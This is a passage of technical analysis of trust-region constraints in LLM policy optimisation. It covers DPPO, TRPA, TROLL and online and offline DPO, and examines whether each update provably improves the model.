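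The probability ratio can wrongly predict whether an update will move the policy further from the old one. Suppose the old policy assigns three tokens probabilities of (0.10, 0.60, 0.30) and the current policy assigns (0.11, 0.70, 0.19). The total variation between them is 0.11, above a limit of 0.10. If the first token has a positive advantage, DPPO blocks its gradient, because its ratio of 1.1 suggests that raising its probability further would increase the total variation. But if each token has its own logit, a gradient step of 0.1 on the first token's log-probability takes probability from the second token, which had gained the most, and gives about (0.125, 0.680, 0.194). The total variation falls to 0.106, so the blocked update would have brought the policy closer to the old one. *Predictive Divergence Masks* avoids this error by estimating how the update would change the divergence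 itself.

### Whether every update helped

None of these experiments shows improvement at every update, and benchmark scores could hardly do so. TRPA's average on the logic puzzles rose by about 75 percentage points over 7,200 steps, or 0.01 points per step. Detecting a gain that small at two standard errors would take about 190 million independent answers from each policy when accuracy is near 50%. At the same average rate, policies 500 steps apart differ by about five points, which takes roughly 750 answers from each to detect. Gains late in training are smaller and would take more answers to detect.

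Short declines are also hard to see in published curves. *TROLL* evaluates on its test sets every ten steps and plots the results smoothed over a sliding window, with the original values in the background. In its chat and mixed-task runs, *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* keeps the checkpoint with the best validation score. This selection would be unnecessary if every update improved that score, because the last checkpoint would always be the best.

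The theory doesn't guarantee that each TROLL update improves the language model. For a 4,096-token response, TROLL's cap of 0.05 nats is about 17,000 times the largest divergence at which the Pinsker–Marginal bound is useful. The cap also applies to the projected distribution, while users get the network without the projection. The paper acknowledges that the network could move arbitrarily far from the old policy without an extra term that pulls it back, and this term penalises the movement but doesn't cap it.

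### How far the reward-based results apply to preference losses

The connection is closest for online DPO with a reference that follows the policy. On tasks with right and wrong answers, its gradient for each prompt has the same direction as GRPO's, so evidence about one method should be informative about the other. But this is true only for the first update on each batch, when a trust region normally has no effect. A trust region would start to matter when online DPO makes several updates on the same responses. Online DPO can then behave differently from GRPO because the DPO loss contains no probability ratio between the new and previous policies.

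Whether a trust-region constraint can transfer to DPO depends partly on its form. Liu and colleagues put PPO's ratios inside the DPO loss, which changed the gradient they were trying to control. TROLL's projection acts on the next-token distributions before the loss uses them, so developers could in principle insert the projected probabilities into the DPO loss without changing its form. The TROLL paper suggests using the projection in other kinds of post-training but tests it only with reward-based methods. In DPO, the projection would constrain the probability of every token the model might choose after a sampled prefix, not only the probabilities of the two compared responses. In the earlier politeness example, it could slow the shift toward the fawning answer but not reverse it.

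The reward-based results are less useful for offline DPO. In the NuminaMath experiments, refreshing the responses every 100 steps closed the whole gap with GRPO without any limit on individual steps. With smaller steps, the policy would take longer to move away from the model that generated the original responses, but the training data still wouldn't include the policy's new mistakes. Ordinary preference data also come without a program to check the answers, so fitting the labels more stably won't necessarily make the model better at the task.
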